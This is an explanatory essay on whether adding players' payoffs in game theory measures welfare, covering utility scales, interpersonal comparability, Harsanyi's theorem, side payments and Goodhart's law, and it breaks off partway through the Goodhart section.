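# Summed utility as a measure of welfare in games, and normalisation by the best and worst attainable sums

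## What does adding up players' payoffs assume?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what happens to each person depends on the choices of several people. A game-theoretic model gives each player a number, called a payoff, for every possible outcome. Economists who compare policies and AI researchers who study whether artificial agents cooperate often want a single number for the whole group, and a common way to get one is to add up the players' payoffs. The summed payoff is also called utilitarian welfare, after utilitarianism, the moral theory that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The average payoff ranks outcomes the same way as long as the number of players stays the same.

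Payoffs usually represent preferences, but a person's preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of her payoff scale. Two analysts can therefore assign different payoffs to the same preferences, add them correctly, and disagree about which outcome is best for the group. One proposed fix is to report where the sum falls between the lowest and highest sums possible in the game. Whether this can work depends on what the original payoffs measure.

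### Games, outcomes and equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. The strategies the players choose together produce an outcome, such as receiving a sum of money, winning, or feeling guilty. The theory uses only the players' evaluations of the outcome, and the payoffs express those evaluations as numbers.

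The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for her whatever he does, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

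A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's options, and the player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. Suppose the row player tosses a fair coin, while the column player cooperates with probability 0.8. The row player's expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1), or 3.3, and the column player's is 1.8. Mixed strategies matter because some games have no equilibrium without them. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides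 match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have done better by switching. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players can randomise.

### How choices between gambles yield a payoff

Averages of this kind need more than a ranking of outcomes, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only rank the four outcomes, the top one could just as well be numbered 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better, even though nothing about the person has changed.

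Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to determine the numbers more precisely from choices between gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff (C) to one in Bangkok (B), and Bangkok to Amsterdam (A).

1. Give the worst option the number 0 and the best the number 1, so that u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1.
2. Offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise.
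3. Vary p until the person is indifferent between the two. Say that this happens at p = 3/4.
4. Give Bangkok the expected value of that gamble: u(B) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The result is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. It contains information about the distances between options, because it places Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. But the analyst chose the 0 and the 1 freely. If the analyst had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have been at 4, still three quarters of the way up. The second scale is u′ = 4u + 1. Any two such functions that represent the same person's preferences over gambles are related by a positive affine transformation, which means that one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

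Not everyone has preferences that fit such a scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists exactly when a person's preferences meet four conditions. She must be able to compare any two options (completeness). If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she must like A at least as much as C (transitivity). If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to her as B (continuity). If she likes A at least as much as B, mixing each with the same chance of C must not reverse the order (independence).

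The last condition, independence, is the one people most famously break. In a version of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so people choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. The two choices differ only in what the 66 shared tickets pay, so independence forbids the switch, and no von Neumann–Morgenstern function fits both answers. Decision theorists disagree over whether such people are irrational. Either way, a game table that gives them standard payoffs misdescribes their preferences, even before those payoffs are added up.

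Under this construction, the payoffs of a player who meets the conditions show only which outcomes she ranks best and worst, and how the other two compare with gambles between them. The row player's payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation is three fifths of the way from her worst payoff to her best, so she is indifferent between mutual cooperation and a gamble with a 3/5 chance of defecting alone and a 2/5 chance of cooperating alone. Similarly, she is indifferent between mutual defection and a gamble with a 1/5 chance of defecting alone and a 4/5 chance of cooperating alone.

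### Rescaling one player

If we multiply the row player's payoffs by a positive number k and leave the column player's unchanged, the row player's options keep the same order, because k multiplies every payoff she compares. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) restates the general result that, for any number of players, such a rescaling preserves every best response and therefore every Nash equilibrium. Both players still defect, but the sums of their payoffs change.

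| Outcome | Sum at k = 1 | Sum for any k | Sum at k = 10 | Sum at k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3k + 3 | 33 | 4.5 |
| Row player defects alone | 5 | 5k | 50 | 2.5 |
| Column player defects alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | k + 1 | 11 | 1.5 |

With the original numbers, mutual cooperation has the highest sum. The row player's lone defection has a higher sum when 5k exceeds 3k + 3, that is, when k is above 1.5. The column player's lone defection has a higher sum when 5 exceeds 3k + 3, that is, when k is below 2/3. Mutual cooperation, which most people would pick out as the good outcome, has the highest sum only when k is between those two values.

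At k = 10, the payoffs sum to 50 when only the row player defects and to 33 when both players cooperate. A planner who maximised the sum would therefore have her exploit a cooperating partner, who would get his worst outcome. Even mutual defection, at 11, now has a higher sum than the column player's lone defection, at 5. Yet both players have the same preferences as at k = 1, including their preferences over gambles.

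Adding a constant to one player's payoffs changes the ratios between the sums but not their order. If each of the row player's payoffs rises by 10, the sums become 16, 15, 15 and 12. Mutual cooperation had three times the sum of mutual defection and now has a third more. Multiplying both players' payoffs by the same positive number also preserves the order. The ranking depends on the size of the row player's unit relative to the column player's, and nothing in either player's preferences fixes that relative size.

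The table's symmetry does not justify setting k = 1, because it is partly the modeller's doing. Both players do rank their outcomes in the same pattern and would accept matching gambles, but running both scales from 0 to 5 is a convention. Two people can have identical utility numbers even when their stakes are very different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's holiday example, two people may agree on the order of the three cities and on the 3/4 gamble, while Cardiff is a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other.

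This does not affect standard game theory, in which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpersonal comparisons play no role. Tewolde also allows the constant added to a player's payoffs to depend on what the opponent does, and best responses still stay the same. Add 10 to the row player's payoff whenever the column player defects, and she still does better by defecting in each column (5 against 3, and 11 against 10), so mutual defection is still the equilibrium. But the sums become 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for her lone defection, 15 for his and 12 for mutual defection. This change is more serious than multiplying by k because it alters which outcomes she prefers. She would now rather be exploited, which gives her 10, than have both cooperate, which gives her 3. Tewolde proves that, among transformations that work on each player's payoff at each outcome separately,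 only such rescalings and shifts preserve the equilibria of every game.

Calling mutual cooperation best because 6 is more than 5 therefore requires an assumption from outside the game, that a unit on the row player's scale matters as much as a unit on the column player's.

### Three things called "utility"

Summing players' payoffs measures welfare only if each payoff represents how well that player fares, in a unit that all the players share. Payoffs can seem to meet these conditions because economists use the word "utility" for several things.

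In *‘Utility’*, the philosopher John Broome (1999) traces economists' use of the word to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who used it for a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. According to Broome, its meaning then shifted from the tendency to produce good to the good produced, so that a person's utility came to mean her own good. Later economists added another meaning, in which utility is whatever number represents a person's preferences.

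In the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction, and in the payoff tables of standard game theory, utility measures strength of preference as shown in choice. It has no unit shared between players, as the rescaling by k shows. Even with a shared unit, Broome points out in *Lessons from economics*, a person's utility need not be proportional to her good. She may dislike risk to her own wellbeing, and prefer one good hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none. Her utility then rises more and more slowly as her wellbeing rises, so the number reflects both how well off she is and how she feels about risk.

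Suppose that in the running game both players are alike in every respect and each one's wellbeing is the square of their payoff. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 9 units of wellbeing, 18 in all, while a lone defection gives 25 to one player and 0 to the other. The lone defection produces more total wellbeing even though mutual cooperation has the higher total payoff, and neither player's payoffs have been rescaled relative to the other's.

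Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that using these numbers to guide social choice would leave the distribution of income "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling". John Harsanyi answered that the numbers express the subjective importance people attach to their needs and interests, and so have a legitimate place in ethics. Broome sides with Arrow here. He thinks that Harsanyi's reply rests on a misreading of the word "utility", but that Harsanyi had a much better argument available in his own work. Arrow's objection does seem right, at least about how the numbers are constructed. Someone's choices between gambles reveal which gambles she prefers, but we need a further premise to connect those preferences to how much good she gets.

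Happiness is closer to what Bentham had in mind. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call it experienced utility and contrast it with decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters and their decision utility is equal, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

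Economists had set experienced utility aside partly because they thought nobody could observe or measure it. Kahneman and colleagues disagree, and some of their evidence bears on comparisons between people. In a study of colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 of the patients every 60 seconds. The average of the observer's worst and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. Physicians' overall ratings correlated with patients' at 0.67. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people share a common scale for such experiences. The correlations don't establish full comparability, since observers and patients could agree on who is having a bad time while the observers miss a patient who feels far more than he shows or says. But they are some evidence against the view that comparisons of happiness are meaningless. Kahneman and colleagues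 don't claim that happiness is all that matters, and they apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has made it the relevant criterion.

The third kind of payoff is money or points, which are measured in the same unit for every player. If the entries in the prisoner's dilemma are dollars, mutual cooperation pays $6 in total and a lone defection pays $5, and no one can dispute the addition. Multiplying the row player's entries by 10 would no longer be a harmless change of notation, because she would be paid ten times as much. But a total in dollars need not measure welfare, because people do not value money in proportion to its amount. Daniel Bernoulli showed in 1738 how a theory of choice can accommodate someone who would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $200 or nothing. A dollar may also do far more for a poor player than for a rich one. Points in a laboratory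 game or a computer simulation have the same limitation, since the rules define a common unit without establishing what a point is worth to each player.

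## What comparisons between people would make the sum meaningful?

Multiplying the row player's payoffs by ten doesn't change her preferences, but the outcome in which she alone defects then has the highest sum. We could object to the multiplication if we knew how her gains compare with the column player's. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen began to classify what we might learn about such comparisons from a set of utility numbers. Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts extended his classification over the next decade.

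### Degrees of comparability

Sen called a rule that takes one utility function for each person and returns a ranking of outcomes a social welfare functional, as do d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*. If two lists of utility functions carry the same usable information, the rule must return the same ranking for both. We can therefore describe any assumption about comparability by listing the changes to the numbers that lose no information, and allowing more changes means that the numbers carry less usable information.

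The table lists the main classes. In its examples, "she" is the row player of the prisoner's dilemma and "he" is the column player.

| Class | Changes that lose no information | A claim that stays true under those changes | Rules whose verdicts stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | A different increasing function for each person | She prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation | Majority voting; letting one person decide |
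| Ordinal, levels comparable | The same increasing function for everyone | She is better off when both cooperate than he is when she exploits him | Ranking by the worst-off person |
| Cardinal, not comparable | Each person's own positive multiplier and own constant | For her, mutual cooperation is midway between mutual defection and defecting alone | The Nash product of gains over a baseline |
| Cardinal, units comparable | One positive multiplier for everyone, each person's own constant | If both defect instead of cooperating, she loses as much as he does | The sum and weighted sums |
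| Cardinal, fully comparable | One positive multiplier and one constant for everyone | All of the claims above | The sum, ranking by the worst-off person, and mixtures of the two |

Numbers that only rank a person's options are ordinal. Von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs are cardinal because they also fix the relative distances between her options. But we can still multiply the row player's payoffs by ten and leave the column player's alone without changing the preferences they represent.

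Unit comparability forbids rescaling one player's payoffs alone. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define a unit comparison as the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's. When the players go from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each gains 2, so the ratio of her gain to his is 1. Multiplying both players' payoffs by ten leaves the ratio at 1, but multiplying only hers changes it to 10, which is wrong if the original ratio was a fact about the two players.

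Unit comparability does not tell us who is better off, because it still lets us add 10 to all the row player's payoffs, which puts her above the column player in every outcome. This can change the ranking given by a rule that looks at the worst-off person. With the original numbers, the lowest payoff is 3 when both cooperate and 0 when the column player defects alone. After the addition, these become 3 and 5, so the rule now ranks his defecting alone above mutual cooperation. Using the rule therefore requires comparing levels of wellbeing.

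Researchers who want a machine to pursue social welfare face the same choice of assumptions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define an aligned agent as one that always maximises expected social welfare over time. They measure welfare with a family of formulas that includes the average, the geometric mean and the lowest utility. The formula they can use depends on how people's utilities can be compared. They also have everyone report utilities between the same two bounds, but warn that this shared range doesn't make the reports comparable.

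### Why the sum needs a common unit but no common zero

Suppose we want to compare the sums at two outcomes, x and y. Write uᵢ(x) for person i's utility at x. The difference between the sums is the total of everyone's individual gains and losses:

S(x) − S(y) = Σ [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]

Now give each person her own constant aᵢ and everyone the same positive multiplier b, so that each utility becomes aᵢ + b·uᵢ. The difference becomes

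Σ [aᵢ + b·uᵢ(x) − aᵢ − b·uᵢ(y)] = b × Σ [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]

Each person's constant cancels when one outcome's sum is subtracted from the other's. The multiplier b can change the size of the difference but not its sign, so the outcome that had the higher sum still has it.

If each person has her own multiplier bᵢ, the difference is Σ bᵢ × [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)], and we can no longer take the multipliers outside the total. When one person gains and another loses, we can make the difference positive by giving the gainer a large enough multiplier, or negative by giving it to the loser. Without a common unit, then, the sum ranks two outcomes reliably only when nobody's interests conflict. For example, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so mutual cooperation has the higher sum for any k (3k + 3 against k + 1).

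The constants cancel only if the same people exist in both outcomes. If x contains an extra person, her constant appears once and stays in the total, so we need to know where zero is on her scale. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, notes that unit comparability may not be enough for judgements about population size or poverty.

A common unit makes the plain sum a possible rule for ranking. d'Aspremont proves that, under two further conditions, it is the only rule based solely on people's utilities.

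- It depends only on information that unit comparability provides.
- It treats people anonymously, so that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference.
- It ranks one outcome above another if someone is better off and nobody is worse off (strong Pareto).

The prisoner's dilemma shows how these combine. We can compare mutual cooperation, (3, 3), with the row player's lone defection, (5, 0). By anonymity, (2.5, 0) is as good as (0, 2.5). Unit comparability lets us add 2.5 to the row player's utility in both, so (5, 0) is as good as (2.5, 2.5). Both players are better off with (3, 3) than with (2.5, 2.5), so (3, 3) is better than (2.5, 2.5) and therefore better than (5, 0). We reach this conclusion without assuming that totals matter.

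The assumption most open to doubt is that only utilities count. d'Aspremont recounts an example of Sen's in which one person's utility falls from 10 to 8 and another's rises from 4 to 7. In one version, a redistributive tax takes from a rich person and gives to a poor one. In the other, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch and a miserable pedestrian enjoys watching it. The sum rises from 14 to 15 in both cases, so any rule based only on utilities must treat them alike. Many people would accept the tax but refuse to count the pedestrian's amusement in favour of the accident, and no comparison between the two people's utilities can settle whether they are right.

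Full comparability, where both gains and levels can be compared, doesn't select the sum by itself either. It also allows a family of rules given by Roberts, which place a weight of 1 − α on average utility and α on the utility of the worst-off person, for any α between 0 and 1. If only levels are comparable, axioms that utilitarians also accept lead to a refined version of ranking by the worst-off person. d'Aspremont calls it disturbing that assumptions about information can account for the whole difference between that rule and utilitarianism. The worry is fair, because whether to give priority to the worst off looks like a moral question, and the answer shouldn't depend on which measurements are available.

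One party can dominate the total even when utilities share a real common unit. Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot choosing between two rooms. It gives 99 per cent credence to a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1 per cent to a theory of absolute duties, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot enters the right room because of a theory it almost entirely disbelieves. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories share a scale, so they treat the large numbers as real stakes and change the rule, for example by using a weighted median. If the theories did not share a scale, the robot's choice would depend on an arbitrary choice of units, as with the row player's tenfold payoffs.

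### Why cardinal utility alone does not escape Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a method of turning people's rankings of three or more outcomes into a social ranking meets three modest conditions, it makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The method must work for any preferences people might have. It must rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. Its ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

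Arrow's framework uses only each person's ranking of the outcomes. Choices between gambles also show how far apart a person's options are, but Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still holds with this extra information if each person's unit and zero are arbitrary. Independence requires us to compare two outcomes using only people's utilities for those two, so each person has just two numbers. The row player, for example, has 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting alone. An increasing function might turn these into 0 and 100, but so does multiplying by 50 and subtracting 150. Any order-preserving change to two numbers can be made this way, by changing the unit and zero. Since these are arbitrary, only the order of each person's two numbers is meaningful, and Arrow's theorem applies.

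d'Aspremont describes exactly which rankings remain if we add strong Pareto. There is a fixed pecking order, in which one person's preferences decide everything, the next person's count only where the first is indifferent, and so on. The Nash product avoids this result by letting a third outcome, the baseline, affect how two others compare, and relative utilitarianism does so by using each person's best and worst outcomes.

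### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that utilitarians before Harsanyi, such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took it for granted that we should add people's utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued for this claim from three premises about gambles.

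1. Each person's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The social preferences, which rank the same gambles on behalf of the group, also meet those conditions.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the social preferences are indifferent between them as well (Pareto indifference).

Take any von Neumann–Morgenstern function for each person, and any such function W for the social preferences. Harsanyi's conclusion is that W is a weighted sum of the individual functions, plus a constant:

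W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

If we strengthen the third premise to strong Pareto, we can choose weights that are all positive.

To see why gambles lead to a sum, imagine that a fair coin decides which player gets to exploit the other. Each player has an even chance of 5 or 0, so each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Suppose there is also a certain outcome that gives each player 2.5. Both players are indifferent between the coin toss and that outcome, so by Pareto indifference a planner acting for the group must be indifferent too. Because the planner also maximises expected utility, she values the coin toss at the average of its two results:

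W(2.5, 2.5) = ½ W(5, 0) + ½ W(0, 5)

The same reasoning applies to every gamble, and only weighted sums (plus a constant) satisfy all the resulting equations. If the planner's utility were the product of the two payoffs, she would value the certain outcome at 6.25 and the coin toss at 0. She would then strictly prefer the certain outcome, even though both of the people she acts for are indifferent between the two.

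This is a strong result from premises that don't involve addition. The most disputed premise is that social preferences satisfy the independence condition. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case in which two people have an equal claim to an indivisible good. If the planner is indifferent about who gets it, the premises imply that she is also indifferent between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that being passed over without a chance is itself a harm, so the two procedures have different outcomes and the premises no longer require indifference. This reply preserves the theorem, but it requires counting fairness as part of what happens to people.

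Even if we accept every premise, the theorem does not determine the weights. One planner may use W = u₁ + u₂ and another W = 10u₁ + u₂. Both satisfy all three premises, but with the original payoffs the first ranks mutual cooperation highest and the second ranks the row player's lone defection highest. We can work out the weights a planner uses from her preferences, but the premises are not enough to work out which weights she should use.

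Requiring equal weights does not settle the matter either. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by ten, a planner who used equal weights must now give the row player one tenth of the column player's weight to keep the same preferences. A weight is an exchange rate between two people's units, so equal weights are meaningful only if the units are already comparable. Harsanyi believed that they could be, and he treated equal weights as a further assumption about utilities in a common unit. The theorem therefore supports using some weighted sum, but not adding payoffs as they appear in a game table.

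### Is the theorem about welfare?

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem need not concern utilitarianism at all, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Utilitarians add up amounts of wellbeing, whereas the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are defined by people's choices between gambles. We could represent the same preferences with other numbers if we stopped calculating a gamble's value by averaging them. The convenience of averaging doesn't show that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure wellbeing.

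A planner can satisfy every premise of Harsanyi's theorem without being a utilitarian, as the earlier example of wellbeing as the square of the payoff shows. A planner who follows Harsanyi with equal weights prefers mutual cooperation, which has the higher total payoff, while a utilitarian prefers a lone defection, which has the higher total wellbeing. The planner is adding up square roots of wellbeing. Because a square root rises more slowly as wellbeing increases, she gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

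One reply is that wellbeing has no quantity apart from the way we weigh it, so there is no separate quantity for the square root to distort. Broome makes an argument of this kind in *Weighing Goods* (1991). The ordinary idea that one benefit is twice as great as another is vague, and one way to make it precise is to ask what risks are worth taking for a benefit. Harsanyi's theorem shows that the numbers that measure benefits in this way are also the ones to add when we weigh one person's good against another's. Since the same scale serves both purposes, Broome thinks we have good reason to call it the scale of wellbeing.

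Whether that reply succeeds depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is the intensity and duration of pleasure, its quantity does not depend on anyone's attitude to gambles, and someone who dislikes risk is cautious about that quantity. If wellbeing is getting what one prefers, it's much less clear what quantity would exist independently of such attitudes, and Broome's proposal looks reasonable. But Broome applies the theorem to what is good for people, and a payoff table usually records only what they would choose. A game theorist using his reply still has to show both that the players choose what is good for them and how their units compare.

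### Can we compare people's wellbeing?

The economist Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that economics could provide such comparisons. He argued that we can observe what two people choose, but neither can measure the other's satisfaction. He accepted that people make these comparisons constantly, but held that they rest on a value judgement and not on science. In 1938 he gave the example of a Brahmin who tells a utilitarian official that he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he did not see how the official could prove him wrong scientifically. The Brahmin's claim amounts to setting k = 10, which is consistent with both his own preferences and the untouchable's.

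However, this argument may also apply to comparisons within one person's life. d'Aspremont endorses the economist Ian Little's point that interpersonal comparisons do rest on observation and introspection. He adds that comparing two people is in practice not very different from comparing one person's utility at two times. I cannot feel last year's toothache alongside today's headache, just as I cannot feel your headache alongside mine, yet few people think that comparisons within a life are pure value judgements. If memory, behaviour and knowledge of the body count as evidence for comparisons within a life, they should also count as some evidence for comparisons between people.

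Harsanyi proposed comparing people by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. An opera lover should ask how much she would enjoy a football match if she had a football fan's upbringing and character rather than her own. Arrow called such judgements extended sympathy. If she can choose between gambles over whose life she will lead, her choices place all those lives on one von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, so everyone's gains and losses are measured in the same unit.

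But the scale belongs to whoever does the imagining, and two people may imagine differently. Harsanyi thought that they would ultimately agree. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, he assumed that causes such as upbringing fully determine what people prefer, so that everyone would share one fundamental preference once we set their personal characteristics aside. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this preference to the Holy Grail and leave the reader to decide whether it exists. Their doubt seems justified. Even if general laws explain why one person comes to love opera and another football, it does not follow that there is a correct preference between being one and being the other.

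Another response is to return to defining utility as happiness. It seems obvious that a man passing a kidney stone suffers more than a man whose tea has gone cold. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure and pain are all that matters to wellbeing, can say this is as plain as most facts about other minds. Kahneman and colleagues found that observers' ratings of pain track patients' own, which gives the hedonist some support.

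But a sum needs a unit, and comparing extreme cases gives only a rough order. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as the unit. Ng uses this idea to defend comparisons of happiness in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In earlier work that d'Aspremont discusses, Ng also argued that the thresholds for noticing various feelings are almost the same from person to person.

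The method is much less convincing when applied to preferences. d'Aspremont cites a case by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which two voters must choose between two candidates and also rank 98 others who are not standing. One voter makes fine distinctions and places 99 steps between her favourite and the rival. The other cares about a single issue and sorts all the candidates into those for it and those against it, so she has only one step. If every step counts equally, the first voter outweighs the second by 99 to 1, even though the second may care far more about who wins. Ng's unit avoids this objection if it counts noticeable differences in pleasure rather than the distinctions people draw, but then it cannot measure preferences that aren't about pleasure.

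Utility is easiest to compare between people when the question is narrow. For example, Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* considers problems where utility can be the distance from each person's home to a public facility, or the vitamins each person absorbs from a share of fruit. These quantities have objective units, but Moulin observes that a person's taste for cake or art does not. The payoffs in most games are closer to tastes than to distances, because they are meant to cover everything a player cares about.

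### Money and side payments

When players can pay each other, money provides a common unit without any comparison of their minds. If the row player's utility is v(x) + c·m, where v(x) is the value of outcome x on her scale, m is the money she receives and c is the utility each dollar adds, then dividing by c converts her utility into dollars. Multiplying all her utilities by ten multiplies both v(x) and c by ten and leaves v(x)/c unchanged, so her dollar payoffs do not depend on the analyst's choice of scale. Game theorists say that players have transferable utility when all their utilities can be converted this way, so that any payoff one player gives up, another receives in full. Transferable utility requires an extra dollar to be worth the same to a player however many she already has, at least over the amounts at stake.

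The sum then has a practical meaning, because it is the total that the players can divide among themselves. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a game in which two players each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A, and −2 each if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. The second player will not choose B without compensation. But their payoffs when both choose B add up to 7, so if the first player pays the second 6, they end up with 4 and 3, and both do better than if both had chosen A. Whenever one outcome has a higher sum than another, payments like this can make everyone better off than in the other outcome.

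Players won't necessarily find those payments. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that unlimited promises of payment can lower the total, since each player uses them to steer the game in her own favour. Geffner and colleagues build on this result by instead having the players promise small amounts over many rounds, with each player free to stop the process. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, an equilibrium of this process can deliver any division of the maximum total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. They measure social welfare as the sum of utilities, which suits a setting where players can transfer utility.

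A total in dollars can rank outcomes differently from a total of wellbeing, because a dollar does some people more good than others. Suppose a council must send night traffic past either a rich owner's house or a poor tenant's. The owner would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it and the tenant up to $100, but an extra dollar does the tenant twenty times as much good as it does the owner. Measured in dollars, the loss is smaller if the traffic passes the tenant, at $100 instead of $1,000. But if one unit of wellbeing is the good a dollar does the owner, the tenant would lose 2,000 units and the owner 1,000.

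In general, a person's willingness to pay for something is the wellbeing it gives her divided by the wellbeing she gets from a dollar. Adding up willingness to pay is therefore the same as adding up wellbeing with larger weights on people to whom a dollar matters less, who are mostly the rich. Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open, and measuring in dollars sets them largely by wealth. This does no harm in bargaining. If the owner pays the tenant $500 to put up with the traffic, both are better off than if it had gone past the owner's house. If the council sends the traffic past the tenant without compensation, the total in dollars is the same, but the tenant is worse off.

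## In what sense is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

A council that adds up willingness to pay can send the traffic past the tenant, who suffers more from it, and count this as the better outcome. Many people would put this down to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a school rewards teachers for test scores, they can raise the scores by drilling pupils in the test questions, and the scores no longer show how much the pupils know.

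Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimises the proxy in place of the goal. This definition requires a goal that exists independently of the proxy. If the players' gains and losses share a unit but the payoff table uses the wrong one, the summed payoff is a faulty proxy for a real total. If they share no unit, there is no real total, and "Goodhart's law" is at best an analogy.

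### Testing the four kinds

Suppose for now that there is a true common unit, and that the original payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma give each player's wellbeing in that unit. A planner wants to maximise G = u₁ + u₂ but uses a table in which the row player's payoffs are k times too large, and so maximises M = ku₁ + u₂ instead. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which fit this mistake to different degrees.

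In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus random noise. The option with the highest measured value is probably good, but noise has probably also raised that value, so we should expect the true value to be lower. The planner's error is (k − 1)u₁, the row player's utility counted k − 1 extra times, so it favours her in every decision instead of varying at random.

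We can still calculate how much is lost by selecting with the wrong weights. Suppose the planner chooses from a large pool of outcomes, and the players' true utilities vary independently across the pool, following the same bell curve. Choosing the outcome with the highest M then raises the true total above the pool's average by (k + 1)/√(2(1 + k²)) times as much, on average, as choosing the one with the highest G. That is 95 per cent as much at k = 2 and 77 per cent at k = 10. In this setting, optimising harder by choosing from a bigger pool still raises the true total on average. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is a good one here, because the planner's choice does not change the correlation between M and G across the pool.

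The extremal kind fits better. In this kind, optimisation leads to conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which rises with height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere. The planner's sum can behave similarly. While some resources are unused, both players can gain together, and M rises along with G whatever the value of k. Once everything is in use, one player can gain only if the other loses, and M can then rise while G falls. The weights were wrong all along, but a planner who had seen only shared growth would have seen no sign of this.

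In the causal kind, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching the pupils anything. An analyst who multiplies the row player's payoffs by ten also raises the sum for mutual cooperation, from 6 to 33, without making anyone better off. This describes our planner only if the planner chooses k in order to raise the sum, not if the planner merely inherited a bad table.

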